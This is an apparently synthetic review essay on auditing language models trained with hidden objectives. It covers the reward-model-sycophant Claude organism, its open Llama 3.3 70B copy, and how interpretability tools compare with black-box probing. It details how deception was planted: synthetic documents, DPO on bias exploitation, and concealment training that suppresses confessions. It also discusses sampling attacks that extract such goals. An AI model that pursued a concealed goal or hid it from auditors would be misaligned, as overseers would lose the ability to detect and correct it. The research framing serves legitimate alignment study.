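# Testing interpretability audits of hidden objectives on open model organisms

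## Hidden objectives, auditing games and the tools auditors use

In an alignment audit, auditors search an AI model for goals or habits that its developers did not intend. The hardest to find is a hidden objective, a goal that shapes the model's behaviour but that the model does not disclose when asked. Auditors can question the model and read its answers. They can also use methods from the field of interpretability to examine the numbers the network computes as it produces an answer.

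In 2025 the AI company Anthropic trained one of its Claude models to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Outsiders could not rerun the experiment because Anthropic did not release the model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta that anyone can download. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 open models. With models like these, anyone with enough computing power can check how much interpretability adds to ordinary questioning.

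### Why good behaviour does not reveal a goal

Developers commonly finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make errors that a chatbot can learn to exploit. In its experiment, Anthropic planted the goal of reward-model sycophancy, which means doing whatever the chatbot predicts reward models will score highly, even when users would not want it.

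For one of the planted biases, invented training documents state that reward models score recipes higher when they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. A model that has learned this and aims for high scores from reward models will put chocolate in its recipes.

When asked for brownies, a model with a hidden bias towards adding chocolate to recipes gives a good recipe with chocolate in it, as a helpful model would. The two models also give the same answer when asked to fix a spreadsheet formula. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under one than the other, so even ten thousand answers like these would not help an auditor tell the models apart. The auditor needs a request that the two models would answer differently. To test for the bias, Sheshadri and colleagues had a helper model write questions about dishes such as hummus, sushi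 rice and Caesar dressing, but they already knew what the bias was. An auditor who does not know has no particular reason to ask about hummus. If one request in 500 exposes the difference, a hundred random requests have about an 18% chance of including even one that does.

Chocolate hummus would still be only a symptom, since a model with a harmless fixation on chocolate would produce it too. The auditor has to connect it with other oddities, such as unrequested film recommendations, and then guess that they all stem from a belief about reward models. Asking the model directly does not help if it has been trained to deny everything.

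### Model organisms and blind auditors

Researchers can grade an audit only if they know what there was to find. They therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, to test methods for finding or fixing that flaw. The term comes from biology, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, compared the work to giving mice a disease in order to study it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an August 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, made the case for the approach. It proposed, among other uses, checking which techniques catch deception in a model that researchers know to be deceptive.

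Some readers of the post doubted that organisms whose behavior was trained in so deliberately reveal much about what models will do in ordinary use. For audits, whether a planted flaw is easier to find than a natural one matters much more than whether a drive to please reward models would ever arise by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues concede in AuditBench that planted flaws may be easier to find, since narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internals.

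In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw and another group, which does not know what it is, tries to find it. Checking a guess against evidence is easy, but coming up with the right guess out of thousands is hard, and an auditor who already knows the answer skips that step. Almost any tool looks good to such an auditor. For example, someone who has been told that the secret concerns reward models will see a faint internal signal related to machine learning as a discovery, when without the hint it would be one curiosity among hundreds. Sheshadri and colleagues, who made the Llama copy, found a signal of roughly this sort, but said they could not tell whether it would have helped an auditor because they had not run an auditing game.

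Auditing games with human teams are also hard to repeat, because the auditors must start blind and a team that has learned the answer can't play the same game again. AuditBench avoids this problem by using an investigator agent, a language model given tools and told to find another model's hidden behaviour. The agent remembers nothing from earlier runs, so the same auditor can attempt the same organism sixteen times.

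### How researchers plant a behaviour

Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Changing all 70 billion parameters of Llama is costly, so organism builders mostly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that an input $x$ produces

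$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

If $W_0$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. At rank 64, $B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows, and together they hold about one million. The pair is called an adapter. Adapters are small files that researchers can swap, add together or remove. They suit this work well because one adapter can hold the planted behaviour and another the training to conceal it, and removing both restores the original model for comparison.

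Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to train an adapter. The model learns to predict the chosen text word by word, and what it learns depends on that text.

- **Transcript distillation (TD)** uses example conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour. For each AuditBench behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues used 3,000 such conversations and mixed in 3,000 ordinary ones, so that the model would stay normal elsewhere. For the chocolate bias, the data would be chats containing chocolate hummus.
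- **Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF)** uses invented documents that describe a behaviour or fact. The data would be articles reporting that reward models like chocolate, with no recipe in sight. The model has to get from the description to the deed by itself.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply SDF implants beliefs. After training on documents claiming that cakes bake at 450°F, a model used the false figure when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget and held to it when another model argued against it. Claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world were harder to implant. SDF therefore often creates something that works like a belief, but a builder has to check each case.

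Preference methods go further, because they also train on answers the model should avoid. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to learn from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. For each answer $y$ it measures how far training has shifted the answer's likelihood:

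$$m(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

It then minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[m(y_w) - m(y_l)]\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the copy. Let $y_w$ be hummus with chocolate and $y_l$ hummus without, and set $\beta = 0.1$. At the start the two models are identical, so both shifts are 0 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) \approx 0.69$. If training makes the chocolate version 148 times as likely as it was and the plain version 1/148 as likely, the shifts are about 5 and −5, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong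 way round change its weights the most.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains on individual answers labeled desirable or undesirable, so it does not need pairs of answers. Training raises or lowers each answer's likelihood relative to a baseline that represents the model's typical output.

Builders use the same methods for adversarial training, which here means further training that makes an organism stop confessing its planted flaw. They first pressure the organism until it confesses, then produce versions of the same conversations in which it does not reveal the flaw. SFT trains the model only on these versions, while DPO and KTO also use the confessions as examples of answers to avoid.

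### Black-box and white-box access

A black-box tool uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The simplest example is chatting with the model, but some black-box techniques need more than a normal chat window offers. Auditors can prefill an answer by writing its first words and letting the model continue. They can also have the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which sometimes reveals information the model learned to withhold as the assistant. In a scaffolded tool, a helper model writes many varied prompts for one of these techniques and returns all the results to the auditor. A white-box tool reads or changes the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

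Before anyone had run these games, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case for giving auditors access to a model's internals. As far as the public knew, external auditors of leading models had mostly been limited to sending queries and reading replies. The paper likened this to judging software without being able to read or modify its source code. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so they rely on hunches about which ones matter and miss failures that those hunches do not cover. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying fault. White-box access, which the paper defines as access to weights, activations and gradients and the ability to fine-tune, allows stronger attacks and direct study of the model's mechanisms. Casper and colleagues also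 wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Most of this is hard to dispute as an account of what black-box testing cannot guarantee, but it is weaker as a prediction about who wins an auditing game. The argument is based on what each level of access permits, and an auditor who is allowed to read activations may still learn nothing from them. The paper also does not compare blind auditors with and without interpretability tools on the same model, a comparison that the organisms made possible.

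### Sparse autoencoders

Raw activations are nearly unreadable, partly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons represents each concept as a direction across many neurons, and these directions overlap.

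A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the overlap. It is a small separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector $x$, it first computes how strongly each feature is present:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of dictionary directions $d_i$:

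$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The squared error keeps the reconstruction faithful, and the penalty, scaled by $\lambda$, keeps most features at zero. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used nearly the same method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Newer SAEs differ in detail. For instance, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, set every value below a learned threshold to zero and penalise the number of active features instead of the sum of their values.

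A toy case shows the parts at work. Let activations be just two numbers long, and let the dictionary hold three features: cooking, with direction (1, 0); chocolate, with direction (0, 1); and "reward models like this", with direction (0.6, 0.8). Set $b_d$ to zero and $\lambda$ to 0.1, and let the encoder compute

$$f_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac{3}{4}x_2),\quad f_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - \tfrac{4}{3}x_1),\quad f_3 = \text{ReLU}(1.8x_1 + 2.4x_2 - 10).$$

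| Word the model is processing | Activation $x$ | Features $f(x)$ | Reconstruction $\hat{x}$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "chickpeas" in a recipe | (3, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.3 |
| "chocolate" in a shop advert | (0, 4) | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4) | 0.4 |
| "chocolate" in a hummus recipe | (3, 4) | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0.5 |

In the hummus row, three units of cooking plus four of chocolate would also rebuild (3, 4) exactly, but at a penalty of 0.7 instead of 0.5, so training favours the single "reward models like this" feature. An auditor who sees that feature activate on hummus has a lead worth investigating.

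If the dictionary lacks the third feature, though, the SAE can only show cooking and chocolate, which is accurate but useless to the auditor. Something like this can happen in practice, because the public dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B predates the organisms. According to Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024), the company trained the dictionary on the original model's activations over ordinary internet chat data, and it captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Labels are another weak point, because each feature is an unnamed direction until a person or a language model looks at the text that activates it and names it.

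### Steering and the logit lens

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. The vector can be an SAE direction or the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as one with an honest answer and one with a dishonest answer. Goodfire steered Llama with a feature for pirate speech while asking about the Andromeda galaxy. At a strength of 0.4, a few pirate phrases appeared, and at around 0.5 the style changed completely. By 1.0, many of the facts were wrong. Auditors who steer a model towards honesty face a similar problem, since a strange confession may come from the vector rather than a hidden goal.

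The logit lens needs no training. In its final step, a language model multiplies its last activations by a matrix to score every word in its vocabulary. The lens applies the same matrix to activations from an earlier layer, as if the model had to choose its next word at that layer. If "reward" scored highly while the model was writing a recipe, an auditor would have reason to investigate.

### Measuring what interpretability adds

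Interpretability's advantage is the success rate of auditors who have a white-box tool, minus the success rate of the same auditors without it, on the same model. Write $p(\cdot)$ for the share of blind audits that find the planted flaw with a given set of tools, $W$ for the white-box tool and $B$ for the best black-box tool. Two differences matter:

$$\Delta_{\text{chat}} = p(\text{chat} + W) - p(\text{chat}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{best}} = p(\text{chat} + W) - p(\text{chat} + B).$$

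One successful audit gives a single data point on the success rate with the tool and none on the rate without it, and the team might have found the flaw anyway. Even a matched pair in which only the team with the tool succeeds is weak evidence, because that result would occur a quarter of the time if both teams had an even chance. With sixteen runs per condition and success rates near one half, the difference in success rates on a single organism has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so researchers can detect a modest advantage only by pooling results from many organisms.

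Whether a tool appears to help can depend on the baseline. One AuditBench organism has a hidden scepticism towards AI regulation. The investigator agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 of 16 when it also had an SAE. $\Delta_{\text{chat}}$ is therefore 44 percentage points in the SAE's favour, which shows that the SAE's output carries usable information. But with a scaffolded black-box tool the agent identified the scepticism in 15 of 16 runs, so $\Delta_{\text{best}}$ is 44 points against the SAE. $\Delta_{\text{best}}$ is the relevant comparison when deciding whether to pay for a feature dictionary or demand that a company open up its weights, since the black-box tool is cheaper and needs neither.

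Picking $B$ as the top scorer among several noisy tools somewhat overstates its performance, so a careful study would choose it beforehand using other organisms. A white-box tool that scores lower than $B$ may still be useful alongside it if the two catch different flaws. AuditBench doesn't test this because it gives its agent only one extra tool at a time.

To check a claimed advantage, outsiders need the organism's weights so they can read its activations. They also need its training data, which shows exactly what the builders planted and lets others train a feature dictionary that covers it. Without that data, they need a ready-made dictionary, and few groups can afford to produce one for a 70-billion-parameter model.

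The last requirement is a scoring rule, fixed before the audits begin. AuditBench's agent submits ten guesses, and the run counts as a success if a language-model judge decides that any of them matches the planted behaviour. A stricter rule would lower every score, possibly by different amounts for different tools. The rule also has to define how close a guess must be, because an auditor can find something true without identifying the whole objective, for example by reporting that the reward-model sycophant "puts chocolate in everything".

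## Anthropic's audits of a Claude model trained to please reward models

Much of the early evidence that interpretability helps in alignment audits comes from a single model, which Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Anthropic has since published two further rounds of audits in which AI agents investigate the model. Later work tests the claim that interpretability tools helped auditors find the model's hidden goal. They did help in the 2025 audits, but the SAE that helped was trained on text that included the documents Anthropic used to plant the goal, so it is hard to tell how much the auditors learned from the model's internals and how much from its training data.

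### How Anthropic built the organism

The Claude organism is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes its training. Anthropic first continued the model's pretraining on a corpus that included invented documents about a nonexistent research paper, *Persistent Systematic Biases in RLHF Reward Models*, attributed to a group at the University of Oxford. According to the documents, the paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others would hurt people, such as a dislike of answers that advise the user to see a doctor.

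At this point the model had learned about the biases but had not been trained to act on them. SFT and reinforcement learning then taught it to exploit 47 of the 52 in its answers to users, and to hide this. The other five were left out to test whether the model would also exploit biases it had only read about. If it does, a general aim of pleasing reward models explains its behaviour better than 47 separate habits do.

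The model's goal of getting high scores gives it a reason to hide why it adds chocolate to hummus. According to one of the invented biases, reward models give extremely low scores to any answer acknowledging that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that Marks and colleagues also put a fixed tag in front of each invented document during training, to keep the model from revealing its goal when an auditor has it generate text from an empty prompt.

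In the discussion of the post *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) estimated that building the organism took 8 to 12 months of full-time work for one person, with about 30% of that time spent getting synthetic document fine-tuning to work. Marks guessed that a second organism of similar quality would now take 1.5 to 3 months.

Anthropic's audits for this goal, by people and by AI agents, all used the same Claude organism. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in the same discussion that most auditing methods will score near 0% or 100% on any given organism, and that the same method may perform very differently on another. If he is right, a tool's success on the Claude organism is weak evidence that it will work on others, even if the audit is rerun many times.

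### What the human teams showed

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three of them found it. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, written by a co-author of the game, explains how interpretability could help them. Anyone who chatted with the model for long enough would notice oddities, such as chocolate in savoury recipes or Python variables named in camelCase, contrary to convention. These could have been unrelated quirks, but interpretability techniques can show that they are connected, because the model represents the concept of reward-model biases while producing them, and that representation affects what it writes.

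So the tools contributed most at the hardest step, connecting the symptoms to a motive. The same co-author cautions that the paper did not show that interpretability was the most effective way to win the game, and that it did show that some behavioural techniques can work well too. Nobody had measured $\Delta_{\text{best}}$, the difference between auditors with the white-box tool and auditors with the best black-box one. Four teams were also too few to settle the matter, because three wins in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

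Two of the behavioural techniques have numerical results. In user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message. In third person sampling, the auditor drops the chat format and gives the model a passage about the assistant to continue. The version of this prompt that Sheshadri and colleagues published mentions an assistant that inappropriately adds chocolate to recipes, and stops just before naming the root cause.

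Sheshadri and colleagues cite the rates that Marks and colleagues reported for the Claude organism. User persona sampling revealed information about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples, and third person sampling did so in 11.4%. An auditor can make up for low rates by drawing more samples, which takes little compute. If the samples are independent, an auditor who draws 100 user messages has about a 70% chance that at least one reveals such information, and the chance is about the same with ten third-person continuations.

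The auditor still has to notice the revealing sample among the others, and can't know beforehand that it will be about reward models. The third-person prompt also requires an auditor who has already noticed the chocolate and suspects that several strange behaviours have one cause. Even so, an organism that reveals its hidden objective in one continuation out of nine is not a very demanding test of whether auditors need access to a model's internals.

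Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, raised a related worry in the comments on Marks's post. Behavioural probing is very powerful in games like this one because current models are unreliable at concealing secret aims, but Greenblatt does not expect it to work on the AI systems that would be most dangerous. If so, the game could understate the eventual value of interpretability. That is a reasonable argument for building model organisms that keep secrets better, but it is not evidence that today's interpretability tools work better than the game showed.

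### AI agents play the same game

In July 2025 Anthropic published *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, in which AI agents replaced the human teams. One agent, the investigator, could chat with the organism, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. Working alone, it solved the game 13% of the time under conditions Anthropic considers realistic. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and added an outer loop that pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

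Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, will include at least one success about 43% of the time. Pooling therefore did about as well as running the agent four times and always recognising the right answer when it appeared. Recognising the right answer takes work, though, and pooling may also have combined clues that no single agent had put together.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to winning. Semantic search retrieves passages close in meaning to a query, so an auditor who has noticed a strange habit can look for training text about it without guessing the exact words. In one example from Anthropic, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. This habit is a symptom, like the chocolate, and an agent without interpretability found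 it too.

Anthropic released a log of a single run by that other agent and labelled the run a win. The tools in the log include ones for chatting with the model, prefilling its answers, having it continue raw text and searching the training data, but no interpretability tool. By turn 30 the agent suspected that the model had picked up a commercial bias from training against a reward model. At turn 126 it searched the training data, got more than 175 matches for patterns of bias, and came across the fictitious Oxford study. By turn 132 it had concluded that the behaviour came from training on fictional research.

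The agent would have done better to stop there, but it continued for about 650 more turns. It noticed strange behaviour in conversations about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting, and concluded that the fabrication must extend far beyond studies of reward models. In its final report, it listed 139 behaviours, although the invented study describes only 52 biases, and attributed them to coordinated false content in almost every field of knowledge. Its account of the root cause omits the idea that the model is trying to score well.

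Presumably the run counted as a success because the agent had named the study and linked the behaviour to it. If so, an auditor who can search the training data may pass by finding the planted documents, without working out the model's objective. Finding them is still useful to a developer, who could remove the documents and retrain, but it is a poor measure of how well an auditor can infer a goal from the model itself.

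The log also shows that the agent started with some hints. In its first notes, it recorded that the model had gone through reinforcement learning against a reward model, and that its own task was to find the root cause of the misalignment and all the behaviours stemming from it. The mention of a reward model is a mild hint, since most chatbots go through such training. The mention of a root cause is a stronger hint, because it implies that the model's odd behaviours are related. Someone auditing an ordinary model, with no planted flaw, would have to work out whether they are.

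Anthropic's main caveat is that it developed the agents on the same game it used to test them. It took measures against overfitting, but people who try out instructions on a game whose answer they know will tend to keep the ones that lead to it. The 13% and 42% may therefore be higher than the agents would achieve on an unfamiliar organism. The ranking of tools may also be unreliable, because tuning could have led the agents to favour whatever works on this particular model.

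Tools that help AI agents may not help people. The AI investigators sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways that a human would not, and Anthropic says this limits what one can conclude about human auditors. Greenblatt plausibly suggested that an AI agent might succeed only with a tool that saves it some effort or initiative, while a human team without the tool would just work harder.

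*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind game that Anthropic ran with three models trained to sabotage its work, but not to hide the sabotage, and two benign models. A human auditor classified all five correctly using an automated agent's behavioural transcripts. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, and the auditor caught the other two by reading the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour.

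### Interpretability with and without the training data

Interpretability and semantic search were not entirely separate tools in the 2025 audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the July 2025 agents could win when Anthropic gave them an SAE trained on the same data as the organism, but failed with an SAE trained on a corpus that lacked the invented documents. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the SAE in the human game was also trained on those documents.

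This matters because auditors learn what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. If the SAE's training text contains many documents about biases in reward models, the SAE is likely to learn a feature for that subject, and the passages the auditor reads may well be the planted documents themselves. The auditor has then used the model's activations to find the incriminating training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE used this way amounts to a complicated interface for semantic search.

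That is a little harsh, since the activations still do something that search alone does not. They tell the auditor which of the model's answers the documents bear on. But the comparison needed to measure interpretability's contribution has to keep access to the data fixed. Let $D$ stand for search of the training data and $W$ for a white-box tool that has not itself learned from the planted documents. There are then two differences to measure:

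$$\Delta_{\text{no data}} = p(\text{chat} + W) - p(\text{chat}),$$

$$\Delta_{\text{data}} = p(\text{chat} + D + W) - p(\text{chat} + D).$$

An outside auditor who has a model's weights but not its training data should care about $\Delta_{\text{no data}}$, while a developer auditing its own model has the data and should care about $\Delta_{\text{data}}$. Comparing plain chat with and without an SAE trained on the documents measures neither, because the SAE contains some information from $D$.

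The Claude organism is also unusually easy to audit by searching its training data. The documents describe each bias and explain that reward models favour it, and Roger thinks embedding-based search of the data "obviously helps a ton" here. A model that learned to exploit its reward model during ordinary training might have no such documents. Its habits could come from millions of small rewards, none suspicious by itself, and a search for "reward model" would find nothing useful.

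In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a rerun of the game that comes much closer to measuring the two differences. They trained an SAE on generic text unrelated to the organism. They also trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a newer tool in which one model describes an activation in ordinary prose and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Then they gave an investigator agent different combinations of these tools and either none of the organism's training data, only the pretraining corpus, or all of it. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the 2025 paper, which would have given it the answer.

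| Tool given to the agent | No training data | Pretraining corpus only | All training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE trained on generic text | No reliable gain | No reliable gain | No reliable gain |
| NLA trained on generic text | Higher success rate | No gain | Higher success rate |

The SAE showed the agents features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The agents could already find those biases by chatting with the model, so the SAE added little that they needed. This is consistent with the 2025 finding that interpretability was key, because the earlier success involved an SAE whose training data included the documents. It suggests that the earlier success depended on those documents.

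Agents with only the pretraining corpus did better than agents with all of the training data. That corpus contains the invented documents, and these agents often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford study almost immediately. For them, the NLA was almost a distraction. Agents with all of the data tended to assume that misalignment comes from the later stages of training, so they spent most of their searches there and missed the documents more often. The NLA did help these agents. A developer with an enormous training set may be in much the same position, having the evidence but not knowing where to look.

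When agents with the NLA won without any training data, they usually started from an oddity they noticed in conversation, such as chocolate in a recipe. They then applied the NLA across the answer and found descriptions of the behaviour as a known reward-model bias, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The NLA helped them connect the quirks they had already found, which is also what the co-author of the original game credited interpretability with doing. It did not help them find significantly more of the planted quirks.

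This result also calls for caution. The rerun used a different auditor and different software from the July 2025 study, so their success rates cannot be compared. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the earlier grader gave too little credit to reports that established the model's awareness of its biases through its internals instead of its training data, and they added a clause to correct this. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the automated grader agreed with them, and then froze it. The correction seems fair, but the NLA's developers wrote the rule under which it won, and the 2025 scores probably undercounted wins by interpretability, by an unknown amount.

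The phrase "no training data" also needs qualifying, because Anthropic built the NLA from a copy of the organism, whose weights already contained what the documents had taught. An auditor who holds the weights could do the same, so the method is legitimate. The choice of layer is more of a problem. Anthropic trained the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work on the same organism had located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but never the reward models behind them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used that depth for the NLAs in their main evaluations, and an auditor new to this organism might well have started there.

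## An open copy of the hidden objective on Llama 3.3 70B

In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues released their copy of the Claude organism, built on the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B. Several of them, including Sam Marks and Johannes Treutlein, had worked on the original game, and the post appeared on Anthropic's alignment blog. Anthropic was therefore repeating its own experiment publicly, so any independent check has to come from the people who use the copy.

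The release includes the invented documents, the later training data and the model itself. The auditing-agents account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts two sets of 63,300 training examples for exploiting the biases, one for supervised training and one for DPO. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* uses 3,573 pairs of concealing and confessing answers and three adapters, one from each stage of training. Together with Goodfire's feature dictionary, these materials give outsiders nearly everything they need to measure what interpretability adds. The main thing missing is a blind audit with a scoring rule.

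### The recipe

The first stage trains Llama on the same invented documents that Anthropic used for the Claude organism. The documents are formatted as plain text rather than chat to imitate further pretraining.

The second stage teaches Llama to exploit the biases that the documents describe. Anthropic had used supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, which needs complex infrastructure that open-source software supports poorly, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced both with DPO. They sampled six answers to each prompt from UltraChat, a public collection of chat data. For four of the answers, they told the model to maximise its reward-model score and plan which biases to exploit, then cut the plan from the text. They gave no such instruction for the other two. A language-model judge scored each answer by how many of the applicable biases it exploited. For example, a hummus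 recipe with chocolate and needless decimal places in the quantities would score 2, and a plain recipe would score 0. DPO trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers over the two lowest, so it learned to exploit the biases without being told to.

The "reward" in this stage is a count from a checklist, not the output of a reward model. A model can therefore do well by learning the checklist, whether or not it learns an objective concerning reward models.

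The third stage trains the model to hide its objective. Claude devised ways to make the model reveal the objective and turned each one into a conversation. In some runs Claude could write the opening words of the model's replies, and in some it knew the biases. The researchers sampled answers to these conversations with and without an instruction to hide the objective. They kept pairs in which only one answer revealed it, and used DPO to favour the other answer.

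| | Claude organism | Llama organism |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
| Invented documents | Anthropic's corpus on 52 biases | The same corpus |
| Fixed tag before each document | Yes | No |
| Training to exploit the biases | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DPO on high- and low-scoring answers |
| Training to conceal the goal | Reinforcement learning | DPO on concealing and confessing answers |
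| Held-out biases | 5 | 5 |
| Availability | Inside Anthropic | Public, as rank-256 adapters |

Each stage adds a new adapter of rank 256 and keeps the earlier ones frozen. The final model uses the sum of all the adapters. For a weight matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, an adapter has about 4.2 million numbers, or 6% as many as the matrix. The learning rate for the documents was 40 times the rate for the two DPO stages.

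The post says that the documents describe 52 biases, but its split accounts for only 51, with 46 used for training and 5 held out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a split of 47 and 5 for the Claude organism. The missing bias may be the one against admitting flaws in RLHF, which the concealment stage trains separately, but that is a guess. The discrepancy hardly affects the results below, although anyone who scores audits by the share of biases found will have to choose which total to use.

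### Exploitation and confession

Sheshadri and colleagues measured exploitation on five of the trained biases and all five held-out ones, with 100 prompts for each bias. Claude wrote the prompts so that applying the bias would look obviously out of place. For example, one prompt for a bias towards asking users about their favourite sports teams was a question about the chemical composition of a tennis ball. DPO raised exploitation of both the trained and the held-out biases, and the concealment stage did not undo this. Because the prompts were written to give the model an ideal opportunity to apply a known bias, an auditor asking ordinary questions would see the biases less often than these rates suggest.

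Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone made the model exploit the trained biases more than before, but it exploited the held-out ones less than it had after training on only the documents. The researchers suspect a flaw in their filter. They had tried to remove every example in which a held-out bias was applied or could have been, but it is harder to judge whether a bias could have been applied than whether it was. Some examples in which the model could have applied a held-out bias but didn't probably got through.

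Suppose that chocolate had been a held-out bias and that a dessert menu with an obvious place for chocolate, but none in it, had passed the filter. Supervised training teaches the model to copy the whole answer, including the absence of chocolate. DPO trains the model only on the contrast between two answers, so if neither contains chocolate, the pair provides no training signal about chocolate. The preferred answer still exploits more of the other biases, and the model can generalise from that.

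This explanation is plausible, but the post does not test it by repeating the supervised run with a better filter. If it is right, it weakens the post's conclusion that DPO instils hidden objectives more effectively than supervised training. The supervised model would have failed because its data accidentally taught it restraint, and with cleaner data it might have generalised too.

To measure how often the model confessed, the researchers ran 100 conversations at each stage with the same automated questioner that had produced the concealment data. Before the concealment stage, the questioner often got the model to talk about reward-model biases. In one example, the model was asked why it had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds. It attributed this to the reward models used in its training and cited the invented Oxford study. After the concealment stage, it said it found the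 format helpful. Confession rates fell to near zero, even when the questioner knew the biases or could write the start of the model's replies.

The earlier confessions show that the model had the relevant knowledge and could state it. Its later silence is weaker evidence of concealment than it seems, because the test used the same kind of attack as the training. A fairer test would use kinds of questions that the model has not been trained to resist.

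### Why persona sampling failed

Two sampling techniques had worked on the Claude organism. In one, the model writes the user's next message, and in the other, it continues a passage about the assistant. Both also revealed the Llama organism's objective before the concealment stage, the second more often than the first. After that stage, they almost never revealed it, compared with rates of 1.2% and 11.4%, respectively, on the Claude organism.

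Sheshadri and colleagues drew 100 samples with each technique, which is too few to establish a difference between the organisms for user messages. If the Llama organism revealed its objective at the Claude organism's rate of 1.2%, 100 samples would contain no revelations about 30% of the time and at most one about two-thirds of the time. The difference is real for the passage about the assistant, because at a rate of 11.4% the chance of no revelations in 100 samples is about one in 180,000.

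The missing document tag cannot explain this, because Anthropic added the tag to prevent leaks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) left out a similar tag when they implanted beliefs in other models, because it ties the new knowledge to a trigger and partly suppresses that knowledge when the trigger is absent. The Llama organism should therefore leak more without the tag, and it did leak before the concealment stage.

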